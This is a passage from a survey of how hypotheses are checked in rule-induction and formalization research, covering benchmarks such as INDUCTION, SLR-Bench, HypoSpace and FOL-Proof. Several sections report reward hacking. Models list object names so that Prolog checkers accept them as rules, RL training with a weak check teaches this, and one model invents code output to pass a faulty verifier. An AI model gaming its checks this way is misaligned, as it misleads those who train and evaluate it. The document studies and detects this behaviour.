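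At least one of the 64 hypotheses was correct in 46.4% of trials, but a correct one remained in only 34.5% after they were condensed to eight. The pipeline got the held-out example right 95.9% of the time when a correct hypothesis remained, and 37.0% of the time when none of the 64 was correct.

Only 4.3% of the wrong hypotheses led to a program that fitted all the examples after revision. Parab and colleagues conclude that revision mostly fixes coding errors, such as crashes, and that generating better hypotheses would help most. Failed trials used an average of 136 revisions, compared with 50 for successful ones.

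Some of the failures were unavoidable, however. Each function had 11 trials, and the number of examples increased from none in the first to ten in the last. With no examples or just one, even a perfect reasoner would often have to guess.

### When the loop fits the observations too closely

A loop that stops as soon as a hypothesis fits the observations can accept patches that fit only those observations. Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4 write such a patch for a list puzzle. It first proposed removing the number 2, then, after feedback, proposed removing 6 if the list contains a 6 and removing 2 otherwise. They also suspect overfitting on MiniSCAN, where writing one rule set per round scored 95%, while writing five and keeping the one that fitted best scored 85%.

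If an observation is wrong, the checker returns it as a counterexample to the correct rule. When one of the eight examples in each list puzzle was wrong, the scores of models revising rules using the checker's feedback fell from 35.6% to 15.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 36.0% to 13.2% for Claude-2. GPT-4, which proposed a single rule and did not revise it, fell only from 42.4% to 38.8%, though differences between the models may explain part of this.

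In the trials of Parab and colleagues, fitting all the examples was much better evidence that a program would generalize when a correct hypothesis had reached the coding stage. When a program fitted all the examples, the pipeline also got the held-out example right about 98% of the time if a correct hypothesis had reached that stage, compared with about 29% if all 64 hypotheses were wrong. Even passing the held-out example was weak evidence that a program matched the true rule, since the judge model classified 45.4% of the programs that passed it as not matching.

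Hypothesis Frontier has the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's final formulas fitted all the given worlds in 89.1% of the harder problems, but were correct in all the held-out worlds in only 32.8%. Repeated prompting reached 78.1% and 29.7%, so a lead of 11 points on the given worlds shrank to 3 on the held-out ones. With Grok 4.5, repeated prompting did better on the held-out worlds, at 25.0% compared with 18.8%.

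Simplifying the formulas afterwards slightly raised the share of problems with a formula that was correct in every held-out world, from 30.4% to 33.6%. The average size of the fully correct formulas for the 300 problems fell from 40.9 to 32.5 nodes. In the most extreme case, the simplifier reduced a formula from 762 nodes to 16, and the number of held-out worlds in which it was correct rose from none to all five.

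Simplifying a correct rule can also make it wrong. One of ALBI's tasks was to find the rules of Andersen's analysis, which works out what the pointers in a program can point to. The task had no negative examples, so running a hypothesis in Prolog could never show that it was too general. GPT 5.4 Pro found a correct rule. When ALBI then prompted it for a simpler one, it replaced the correct rule with a wrong one that still passed.

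Another approach is to have the model revise a general description of the rule after an error, then write the code again from scratch in a separate stage. *Think Through a Bottleneck* proposes this method because a model that sees its code and its errors together tends to add special cases for particular examples. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC, GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% with this method, compared with 51.9% when it revised the code directly for the same maximum number of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.4%, compared with 54.4%. Having the model write the same kind of description without separating the stages worked much less well. The method still stops at the first program that reproduces all the examples, so if that program is wrong, there is no error to prompt another revision.

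## When several rules fit the same observations

Observations underdetermine a hidden rule if at least two rules fit them but disagree about other cases. A checker that tests rules only against the observations passes all of these rules, as with the CodeARC programs that fitted ten examples and then failed. Choosing between the rules requires more observations or some other reason to prefer one, such as its simplicity.

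### A shorter rule that is wrong

In the world of three web pages, the labels {2, 3} fit both the hidden rule, "every R-successor of x has P", and the rule "something bears R to x" (∃y R(y, x)). *INDUCTION* measures formula size by counting every quantifier, connective, predicate and variable. By that count the hidden rule has 9 nodes and the other has 5, so choosing the shortest rule that fits would give the wrong one.

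A second world separates them. It contains objects 4 and 5, R holds only for (4, 5), and P is true only of 5. The hidden rule gives {4, 5}, because the only R-successor of 4 has P and 5 has no R-successors. "Something bears R to x" gives {5}, so observing a positive label for 4 eliminates this shorter rule.

Other rules still fit both worlds. For example, "x has at most one R-successor" gives the observed sets, {2, 3} in the first world and {4, 5} in the second. Ruling it out requires a third world, such as one where 6 links to 7 and neither has P. In that world, the hidden rule gives {7}, while this one gives {6, 7}.

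No finite number of worlds can eliminate every competing rule. For example, if the hidden rule is "Every R-successor of x has P", then "Every R-successor of x has P, unless the world has more than 1,000 objects" agrees with it in every world of 1,000 objects or fewer. A finite set of examples, called a characteristic sample, can identify some string functions, but only because the learner knows in advance which class the function belongs to.

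### Worlds that eliminate rivals

Some observations eliminate many more rival rules than others. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with published data on six yeast genes. Biologists had deleted the genes one at a time and in pairs, and recorded whether the yeast survived. Chen and Lin's team listed every logical rule that fitted the results and could be written in a small language, and the list shrank as they added results for more pairs. It shrank most when they added the pair whose joint deletion killed the yeast, although the yeast could survive without either gene alone.

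A benchmark designer who knows the hidden rule can choose observations that eliminate rival rules. Batzoglou did this in *INDUCTION* by requiring each world to eliminate at least one formula from his pool of rivals. This makes every world useful and removes many obvious shortcuts. But some rivals may survive every world, and the method doesn't guard against formulas outside the pool.

In one of the simplest problems, the reference formula picks out objects that have neither P nor Q and have an R-successor with P but not Q. GPT-5.2 and Grok4 both answered "x has neither P nor Q, and x has an S-successor". Their formula has 13 nodes, compared with 20 in the reference, doesn't mention R, and labels every object in the problem correctly.

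A designer could add the models' own answers to the pool. For each answer that fits but differs from the reference formula, Z3 can search for a world where the two disagree, and the reference formula provides the labels for that world. The next model may still find a rival that is not in the pool. Outside a benchmark, there is no reference formula to label the new worlds, so someone has to make the observations.

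### Held-out worlds and formula size

A designer can test each accepted formula on new worlds instead of trying to eliminate rivals in advance. Batzoglou generated five held-out worlds for every fully observed *INDUCTION* problem and labeled them with the reference formula. For each formula that had passed on the given worlds, he measured the share of held-out worlds in which it got every label right. For the contrastive problems, he measured the same thing on three new "yes" worlds.

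The results depended heavily on formula size. In this table, "near" means at most one node longer than the reference formula, and "longer" means anything above that:

| Model | Full observation, near | Full observation, longer | Contrastive, near | Contrastive, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok4 | 97.6% | 41.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.6% | 30.4% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6% | 56.9% | 14.8% | 1.4% |
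| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% | 11.0% | 4.7% |

Two things could exaggerate the gap under full observation. Models may write long formulas mainly for hard problems, and the "near" group presumably includes exact copies of the reference, which always match. Batzoglou therefore also compared different models' correct answers to the same problem, leaving out exact copies. Compact formulas matched 86.9% of the held-out worlds and bloated ones 12.5%. The compact formula did better on 92% of the problems and worse on 3%.

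A rough count helps explain this. Ten worlds of ten objects contain 100 labels, which allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different patterns. With 13 symbols to choose from, there are fewer than 10¹⁷ formulas of 15 nodes, so a formula that short is unlikely to match all the labels by luck. Altered versions of the reference formula are an exception, because they agree with it on most objects. Formulas with hundreds of nodes far outnumber the patterns, so many of them could match every label and still be wrong elsewhere.

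GPT-5.2 wrote many formulas of this kind. In one problem, the reference formula was "every S-successor of x has an R-successor with Q". GPT-5.2's answer had 370 nodes and split the worlds into cases by their overall properties. It passed because it labeled every object correctly.

Limiting formula size removes such answers and can change how models rank. When a formula may have at most 25 more nodes than the reference, GPT-5.2's score on the fully observed problems drops from 43.7% to 19.5%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's drops only from 34.4% to 33.9%.

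But such a limit requires a reference formula, and it can't detect a wrong rule that is short. Size also depends on the language. In *INDUCTION*'s language, "x has at most one R-successor" can be written with 12 nodes, as "there is an object y such that every R-successor of x equals y". In a language with a built-in "at most one" quantifier, it would take only 5, while "every R-successor of x has P" takes 9. After the first two worlds, a preference for shorter rules would then favour the "at most one" rule, which is wrong. Choosing the shortest rule therefore amounts to assuming that the hidden rule is probably short in the language being used.

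Testing on held-out worlds requires no such assumption, but it can miss errors. A formula that is wrong in 10% of worlds still matches five random ones 59% of the time. The held-out worlds also come from the same generator as the original ones, so if the generator gave every page at least one link, they would never expose a formula that was wrong about pages without links. In *ABD*, long definitions of exceptions tended to fail on new worlds, but some answers stayed valid only because they were trivial.

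### Why the contrastive scores are so low

Even compact formulas rarely matched the held-out worlds in the contrastive problems. These problems rule out far fewer alternatives to the reference formula, because Batzoglou let two to four shortcut formulas fit all the "yes" worlds, and each "no" world eliminates little besides the shortcut it targets.

In one contrastive problem, the 18-node reference formula was "there is an object with P or Q whose S-successors all bear S to x". GPT-5.2 answered "x has Q or an R-successor" and Grok4 answered "x has P or an R-successor". Both answers have 8 nodes, and both passed even though they differ from each other and from the reference.

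Calling these answers wrong would be harsh, since they satisfy every condition in the problem and are simpler than the reference answer. A perfect reasoner might well have preferred them, so a low held-out score here is mostly evidence about the problems.

### Crediting more than one answer

A designer can also change what counts as a correct answer. The smallest change is to accept any formula equivalent to the reference. The checker then no longer wrongly rejects "no R-successor of x lacks P" when the reference is "every R-successor of x has P". It still rejects "something bears R to x", which fits the three-page world but isn't equivalent to the reference.

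A more generous policy is to accept every rule that fits and report its simplicity separately. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, did this for puzzles about invented categories of animals, where a model must supply missing facts to explain observations. They recorded whether the hypotheses explained all the observations, whether they exactly matched the reference, and how simple they were. The simplicity score is the average number of times the proofs use each proposed hypothesis, divided by the same average for the reference.

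In their example, the reference has three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. The proofs use each three times. A model might instead propose the first two, plus "all rats are mammals", "all squirrels are mammals" and "all cats are hairy". The proofs use these five hypotheses 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2 compared with the reference's 3, so the score is 2/3.

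On the easier puzzles, GPT-5.4 and o3 often explained nearly all the observations but matched the reference noticeably less often. Better prompts raised both scores but did not close the gap. Models also sometimes offered an observation as its own explanation, such as the hypothesis that Amy is cute to explain why Amy is cute, which fits that observation perfectly but explains no others.

The remaining option is to ask for all the rules that fit. *HypoSpace* scores models this way. In one of its tasks, a model is given a top view of three stacks of blocks and told that each is one to three blocks high, so 27 arrangements fit. The benchmark lists all 27 in advance, prompts the model for 27 proposals, and measures how many different arrangements it finds.

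GPT-5 found nearly all 27. In a harder task, 160 diagrams of cause and effect fitted the observations. Every diagram that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed was valid, but they found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the 160 because they often repeated diagrams. Models also favoured simple answers. In a test with logical expressions, none of seven models found a valid expression with more than three operators, although GPT-5 found 61% of the simpler ones. When Chen and colleagues asked for expressions of a specified complexity, four of the seven found some of the complex ones.

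The logical task partly measures wording, though. Its expressions take two yes-or-no inputs, and only 16 functions of two such inputs exist. *HypoSpace* merges expressions that differ in simple ways, such as the order of their parts, but counts many others as separate hypotheses even though they give the same output for every input. This makes sense if each expression represents a different biological mechanism, but no experiment on the inputs and outputs alone could distinguish them.

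Listing the rules that fit the observations shows how much is still undecided, and a scientist could use the list to choose the next experiment. This is practical only when there are few enough rules to write out. The *INDUCTION* problems allow infinitely many formulas, so a full list can't be written.

### Answers that only list the labels

At the extreme, a hypothesis can fit the observations without generalizing by just listing their labels. *INDUCTION*'s formulas can't name objects, but Prolog rules can. In SLR-Bench, a set of train puzzles by Helff and colleagues, a model can therefore name the eastbound trains one by one instead of stating what they have in common. Under the closed-world assumption, any train not on the list counts as westbound, so the list classifies every example correctly and passes the extensional check.

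Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models do this even though the prompt asks for a rule that captures the underlying pattern. They detect it by changing the names of the objects:

1. The checker runs the model's answer on the original puzzle.
2. It gives every train and car a new name, so that `train0` might become `t1`. Colours, lengths and all the relations stay the same.
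3. It runs the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed puzzle.

The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" passes both times because it doesn't depend on the trains' names. A list of names fails the second time because those names no longer refer to anything. The method requires only a second run of Prolog, without a judge model or access to the model's reasoning.

SLR-Bench has 1,000 puzzles, with 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty. The table shows results for the hardest tier, and the last column covers all four tiers. The column of scores without renaming is the sum of the two before it:

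| Model | Passed both checks | Failed only after renaming | Score without renaming | Failed only after renaming, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 5% | 13 |
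| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0% | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano found an acceptable rule for only 3% of the puzzles in the hardest tier. Without the second check, it would have the highest score in that tier, and GPT-5 would come third.

More than 90% of the answers that failed only after renaming came from the harder half of the benchmark. GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of them, so the overall trend mostly reflects one model, but GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern. Giving GPT-5 mini more computation for reasoning increased the number of such answers, but it also raised the model's share of acceptable rules, from 8% to 44% in the hardest tier.

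Helff and colleagues connect the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that passed. None of the models they classify as trained without it, including GPT-4o and the Ministral models, produced any answer that failed only after renaming. But they could only presume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 32B, which did have this training, produced no such answers either. Its successor OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13 such answers.

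### Training with each checker

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The setups differed only in the reward, which came from the ordinary extensional check for one copy and the check on renamed puzzles for the other. The researchers measured both rewards, each out of 10, throughout both runs.

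With the extensional check, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. With the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. Training with the extensional check was therefore enough for this model to learn to give answers that depend on names, and changing the check prevented this. The experiment used one small model with one run per checker, so it can't show how often this happens or how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

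### What renaming does not catch

Renaming detects only answers that depend on names. GPT-5.2's 370-node formula would pass because, like every other *INDUCTION* formula, it contains no names. "Something bears R to x" would also pass. In the train puzzles, a model could describe each eastbound train by its combination of cars and join the descriptions with "or". The answer would still be a list, but renaming wouldn't change its results.

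Testing on new examples catches more bad rules than renaming does. A rule that only lists the known eastbound trains classifies every new train as westbound, so it fails as soon as a new train is eastbound. A rule that lists their descriptions will usually fail too, unless the new trains resemble the old ones. Renaming, however, needs no new labels.

Renaming can also reject a correct rule. If the hidden rule is "pages that page 1 links to", the correct answer fails once page 1 has a different name. Changing the name in the answer too would solve this, but then answers that just list names would pass again. The test therefore suits only tasks whose designers know that the hidden rule doesn't mention particular objects.

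### When false passes harm training

False passes don't always have such a large effect on training. A common training method has the model write several answers to each problem and then compares their rewards. If an answer has reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

A = (r − μ)/σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A wrong answer that passes the check earns the same reward as a correct one, so the two have the same advantage within a group. If all the answers in a group pass, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

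In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors to a checker used to train a model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Always rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect. Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

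The damage also depended on what the checker wrongly accepted. In one run it passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the model learned to open with that word, but its arithmetic stayed mostly correct. In another run, where the word was "python", the model began to write code and invent the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome, because a false pass that is rare at first can become common once a model learns to produce it.

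These researchers planted the errors they studied, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems with about three tests each. A later project added about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra ones. He preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criterion for success before collecting the data.

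The original tests gave the model 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but this made little difference to its ability. On 292 held-out problems, all scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the original tests was 0.20 points worse. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the preregistered limit of 1.5.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and classified 47.57% as wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as invalid test inputs or extra tests that rejected correct code. This part of the analysis was not preregistered. For two other small models, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

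The share of false passes also didn't grow during training. In another preregistered experiment, Zhang repeated the training with those two models for 800 steps and again found no growth, though for one of them the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes, so he concludes that the weak tests mostly rewarded existing errors and didn't teach the models to exploit the tests.

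One likely reason for the difference from the train puzzles is that listing labels works on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same strategy. A bug that passes three tests on one Python problem usually doesn't help on the next. Model size may also matter, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer programs.

His results also suggest a quick check for deciding which problems should get better tests first. Before training, he had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and ran both sets of tests on them. On problems where this turned up false passes, 45.9% of the programs that later earned a reward were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

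## What is lost when an explanation is translated into a formal language

A checker can only test formal hypotheses, so someone has to translate an English explanation first. The verdict then applies to the translation, and to the explanation only if the two mean the same thing. Language models now usually write formulas that parse, but these can still be mistranslations.

### How a translation can go wrong

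*Quantifiers and scope.* Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which has two translations:

- ∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
- ∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

If Ann read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*, the first formula is true and the second is false, because the second requires one book that everyone read. The writer may not have noticed the ambiguity, but the translator has to pick an order for the quantifiers.

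A translation can lose assumptions that the original explanation leaves unstated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Mathematicians take for granted that the set isn't empty. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the translator has to write this assumption down, because the formal statement is false without it.

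The formal language's conventions can also change the meaning. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The claim assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in one model's translation, although it doesn't contain the identity.

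Vague terms have to be made precise when an explanation is translated. To formalize "pages with many links get a positive label", the translator has to choose a number for "many", such as five. If a page with four links has a positive label, the formula fails, but the explanation may still be right. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a separate label, "not decidable", for translations whose faithfulness depends on a choice that the original wording leaves open.

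A translation loses any concept that the formal vocabulary can't express. If the only predicates are "links to" and "is in English", no formula can express "pages about sport". A vocabulary can also be too coarse. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a predicate called `WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents`. A solver treats this as one indivisible property, so it can't conclude that a person who has it works in the news industry.

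### Why a mistranslation can pass

A parser checks only the grammar of a formula, so it accepts both formulas about students and books. With the method in *NL2LOGIC* (2026), which builds formulas piece by piece, about 99% of the larger models' formulas were grammatical, but this is only weak evidence that they were faithful.

Testing a formula against observations catches only some mistranslations. If a translator writes "some" instead of "every" in the rule about links to English pages, the wrong formula still passes when every page in the data has exactly one link. A translator who guesses at the intended meaning may also turn a wrong explanation into a correct formula, and the explanation then gets credit it doesn't deserve.

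Researchers who use translations to answer questions often judge the translations by the final answer, a proxy that *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) describes. This proxy can't distinguish the two formulas if the question is whether Ann read a book, because both give the answer yes. *LOGICPO* (2025) likewise notes that errors of meaning are hard to detect when the logical outcome is correct.

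Proving a translated theorem doesn't show that the translation is faithful. If a translator swaps the quantifiers in the theorem about maxima, it becomes the claim that for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because one can choose the same point. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't establish that the function has a maximum.

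### Comparing a translation with a reference

If a reference translation exists, a solver can check whether a model's formula is equivalent to it. This test is exact, but it shows that the formula is a correct translation only if the reference is correct.

Brunello and colleagues checked the reference formulas in two widely used datasets. FOLIO contains short stories with conclusions to prove or disprove, and MALLS contains sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. Two reviewers with training in logic examined 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from the part of MALLS reported as human-checked. They found that 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas were wrong, most of them grammatical. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences to be ambiguous, so grading against a single reference would reject some defensible translations. As a control,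 they examined 213 student answers that instructors had validated with an automatic tool, and found no errors.

Before discussing their differences, the reviewers disagreed about whether the formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries. These disagreements are far too few to explain the error rates.

Brunello and colleagues then tested three models with the original references and with corrected ones. The score of the best model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66.0% to 86.0% on MALLS. The other two gained 11 to 19 points. The researchers also corrected the list of predicates in the prompt, so part of the gain may come from an easier task rather than fairer scoring. On unambiguous sentences with corrected references, Gemma still got 17% wrong on FOLIO and 6% on MALLS.

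Faulty references may also help explain why published results conflict. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found that chat models such as o3-mini translate sentences into first-order logic well.

*Quizzing the Translation* (2026) reports an audit of 434 translations that confirmed 29 errors. Fourteen were problems of vocabulary and 15 of logical structure. People labeled only 121 of the translations, including all those that a judge model had flagged, so the audit may have missed some errors. Two people both labeled 50 of the translations and agreed on 84% of them.

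### Testing without a reference

One way to check for losses is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. *LOGICPO* compares them by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. But two texts can have similar embeddings and still differ in an important detail, such as a "not".

Another version translates the English back into a formula and has a solver compare the two formulas. This mostly tests whether the model is consistent. If the first formula is wrong, a competent model can describe it accurately in English and then recover the same wrong formula. Clark and Katz tried this on formulas from ProofWriter, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The method accepted 90% of the correct formulas, but also 78% of those with a deliberate error.

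The paper's own method, FOL-Proof, doesn't use a language model to reach its verdict. A hand-written grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence, a fixed program turns these into formulas, and Z3 compares each one with the model's formula. FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula if it is equivalent to any reading. It rejects the formula only if it has searched every reading and none that it can convert is equivalent. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

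Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, half of which had one error in the formula. FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly. The best of three small judge models accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas, but also half of the wrong ones. But Clark and Katz wrote these sentences themselves and adapted the program to each dataset's conventions. FOL-Proof still gave no verdict on 22% of the correct ProofWriter translations, and it would presumably do worse on ordinary prose.

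A grammar may also allow readings that people rarely intend. FOL-Proof accepted five translations that turned sentences like "some dog does not bark" into "no dog barks".

In the same study, three small models, with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, produced 3,000 translations of the long sentences. Of these, 1,712 parsed, but only 692 matched the reference. About 60% of the formulas that parsed failed to match, though some of these may have differed only in their predicate names.

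One can also compare several translations of the same sentence. Two translators who agree may both have misread it, but if they disagree, a solver can find a situation in which one formula is true and the other false, such as Ann and Ben reading different books. The writer can then say whether the original sentence is true in that situation, which is often easier than reading the formulas.

### Statements that compile but are wrong

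Zhang and colleagues measured this problem for Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean checks that a statement is well formed, but not that it matches the textbook, so they had two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade each translation that compiled. They accepted a translation only if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10.

An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search for definitions and see Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges accepted 131. Three people reviewed the other 67, and a majority judged 54 wrong. An expert also checked 70 of the accepted translations and found three errors. These results suggest that about 30% of the compiling translations were wrong.

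In one case, the textbook stated a condition about every loop in a region. The agent's version required only that some loop exist, without relating it to the original loop. A loop that stays at a single point always satisfies this, so the condition had no effect.

With Lean's error messages, the agent produced more accepted translations but also more of these errors. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected nine. With error messages alone, 203 compiled, of which the judges accepted 127 and rejected 76. The feedback helped overall, but it could only guide the model towards a valid statement, not towards the intended one.

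Newer models do much better. Without tools, 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only four as wrong. They attributed the rest to the judge, to defects in the textbook statements, or to both. In nine cases, Lean proved that two translations were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other or otherwise graded them differently.

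Zhang and colleagues show why judge errors matter more as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of a system's translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of the rejections are real errors. The true error rates of the two newer models remain unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own output.

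### Inventing the missing vocabulary

Choosing the right predicates is a large part of translation. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) found that giving models the correct predicate names helped greatly, but training them to find the names in a separate step didn't work well.

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent predicates that a rule-learning system lacks. The system has to learn nine types of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. Its vocabulary covers only which cards are in a hand and each card's suit and rank. The researchers disguised the hands as trains so that the language model wouldn't recognise poker.

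With this vocabulary, the rule learner Aleph failed on all nine types. To recognise a pair, it had to express that two different cards have the same rank, but it couldn't introduce the condition that the cards are different. A language model solved this by inventing `has_duplicate_rank`. For a straight, the model defined predicates for the lowest and highest rank, then required that they differ by four and that no rank repeat. Aleph added a separate rule for the straight from ten to ace.

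Prolog runs each predicate the model invents on some positive and negative examples, and the model can use the results to revise the predicate. In one attempt to learn what a pair is, the model first proposed that two cards share a suit. When Prolog ran this predicate, it was also true of negative examples. The model then tried a predicate that listed suits and ranks, which made the repeated rank easy to see.

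Seven models each made 45 attempts, five for each type of hand. An attempt succeeded if the system learned the rule that the researchers considered correct:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Invented predicates without a check | 58% |
| The model criticises its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog runs the predicates | 80% |
| Prolog, but no access to predicates from earlier hands | 67% |

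Reusing earlier predicates helped most with complicated hands. For a straight flush, the success rate was 94% with earlier predicates and 63% without them. For an ordinary flush, which only requires cards of the same suit, it was 91% with them and 100% without.

However, a new predicate or rule can pass a check without meaning what its name suggests. Yu and colleagues report a rule for one pair that only requires the hand to have a duplicate rank. Two pairs, three of a kind and a full house also satisfy it. The rule passed because the negative examples for each type came only from lower-ranking hands, and hands below one pair have no duplicate ranks. The meaning of the name `one_pair` doesn't affect how Prolog runs the rule, so a person has to notice that the definition is too broad.

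### Rules that are hard to write as code

Some concepts are easy to recognise but hard to define. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduces 200 grid puzzles based on real things such as melting ice, pulleys and animals. In one, the solver has to colour a cat's eyes, ears and tail red. A person sees the cat at once, but a program needs a definition of an ear in terms of coloured cells.

Chen and colleagues consider such rules naturally hard to code, so they had models produce the answer grids directly. They didn't compare this with code on the same puzzles, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Python can express any procedure for finding ears, but it is hard to find one that works for cats drawn in different ways. GPT-5.2 solved 48% of the puzzles at least once in 12 attempts, while people got 58% right with a single attempt each.

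The researchers also built a system that does run rules as code. It first proposes real-world concepts that a puzzle might represent, then writes programs based on them. It solved 9 of 17 puzzles, chosen mostly because they had been difficult for models. In a puzzle about candles on a cake, some of its programs fitted every example but deleted parts of the candles or drew inconsistent shadows in the test grid. A language model detected the problem in the output, and a later version had the candles burn down by a fixed number of cells. Knowledge about candles helped because the examples alone had not ruled out the faulty programs.

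When several rules fit a puzzle's examples, the designers count the one they find most natural as correct. In a clock puzzle, "rotate the hour hand by 90°" and "rotate the pointer on the right dial by 90°" both fit, and the designers prefer the first.

### Right answers from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that reading explanations can reveal what checking outputs misses. Beger, Yi and colleagues tested three 2025 models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". They compared the models with people from an earlier study.

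Each model had to give both the output grid and the rule in English. In the text version, numbers from 0 to 9 stood for colours. In the image version, the models saw pictures, as the people had. The researchers then classified each rule by hand:

- *Intended:* it captures the concept the designers had in mind.
- *Unintended:* it works on the examples but relies on something else.
- *Incorrect:* it doesn't work on the examples.

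In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule, but Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. Gemini's rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer was the colour in the middle, but Claude took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to give the right answer.

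These are the results with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. The three middle columns are shares of the correct grids, and the last column is calculated from the published shares for correct and incorrect grids:

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Intended rule, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
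| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | at least 54% |

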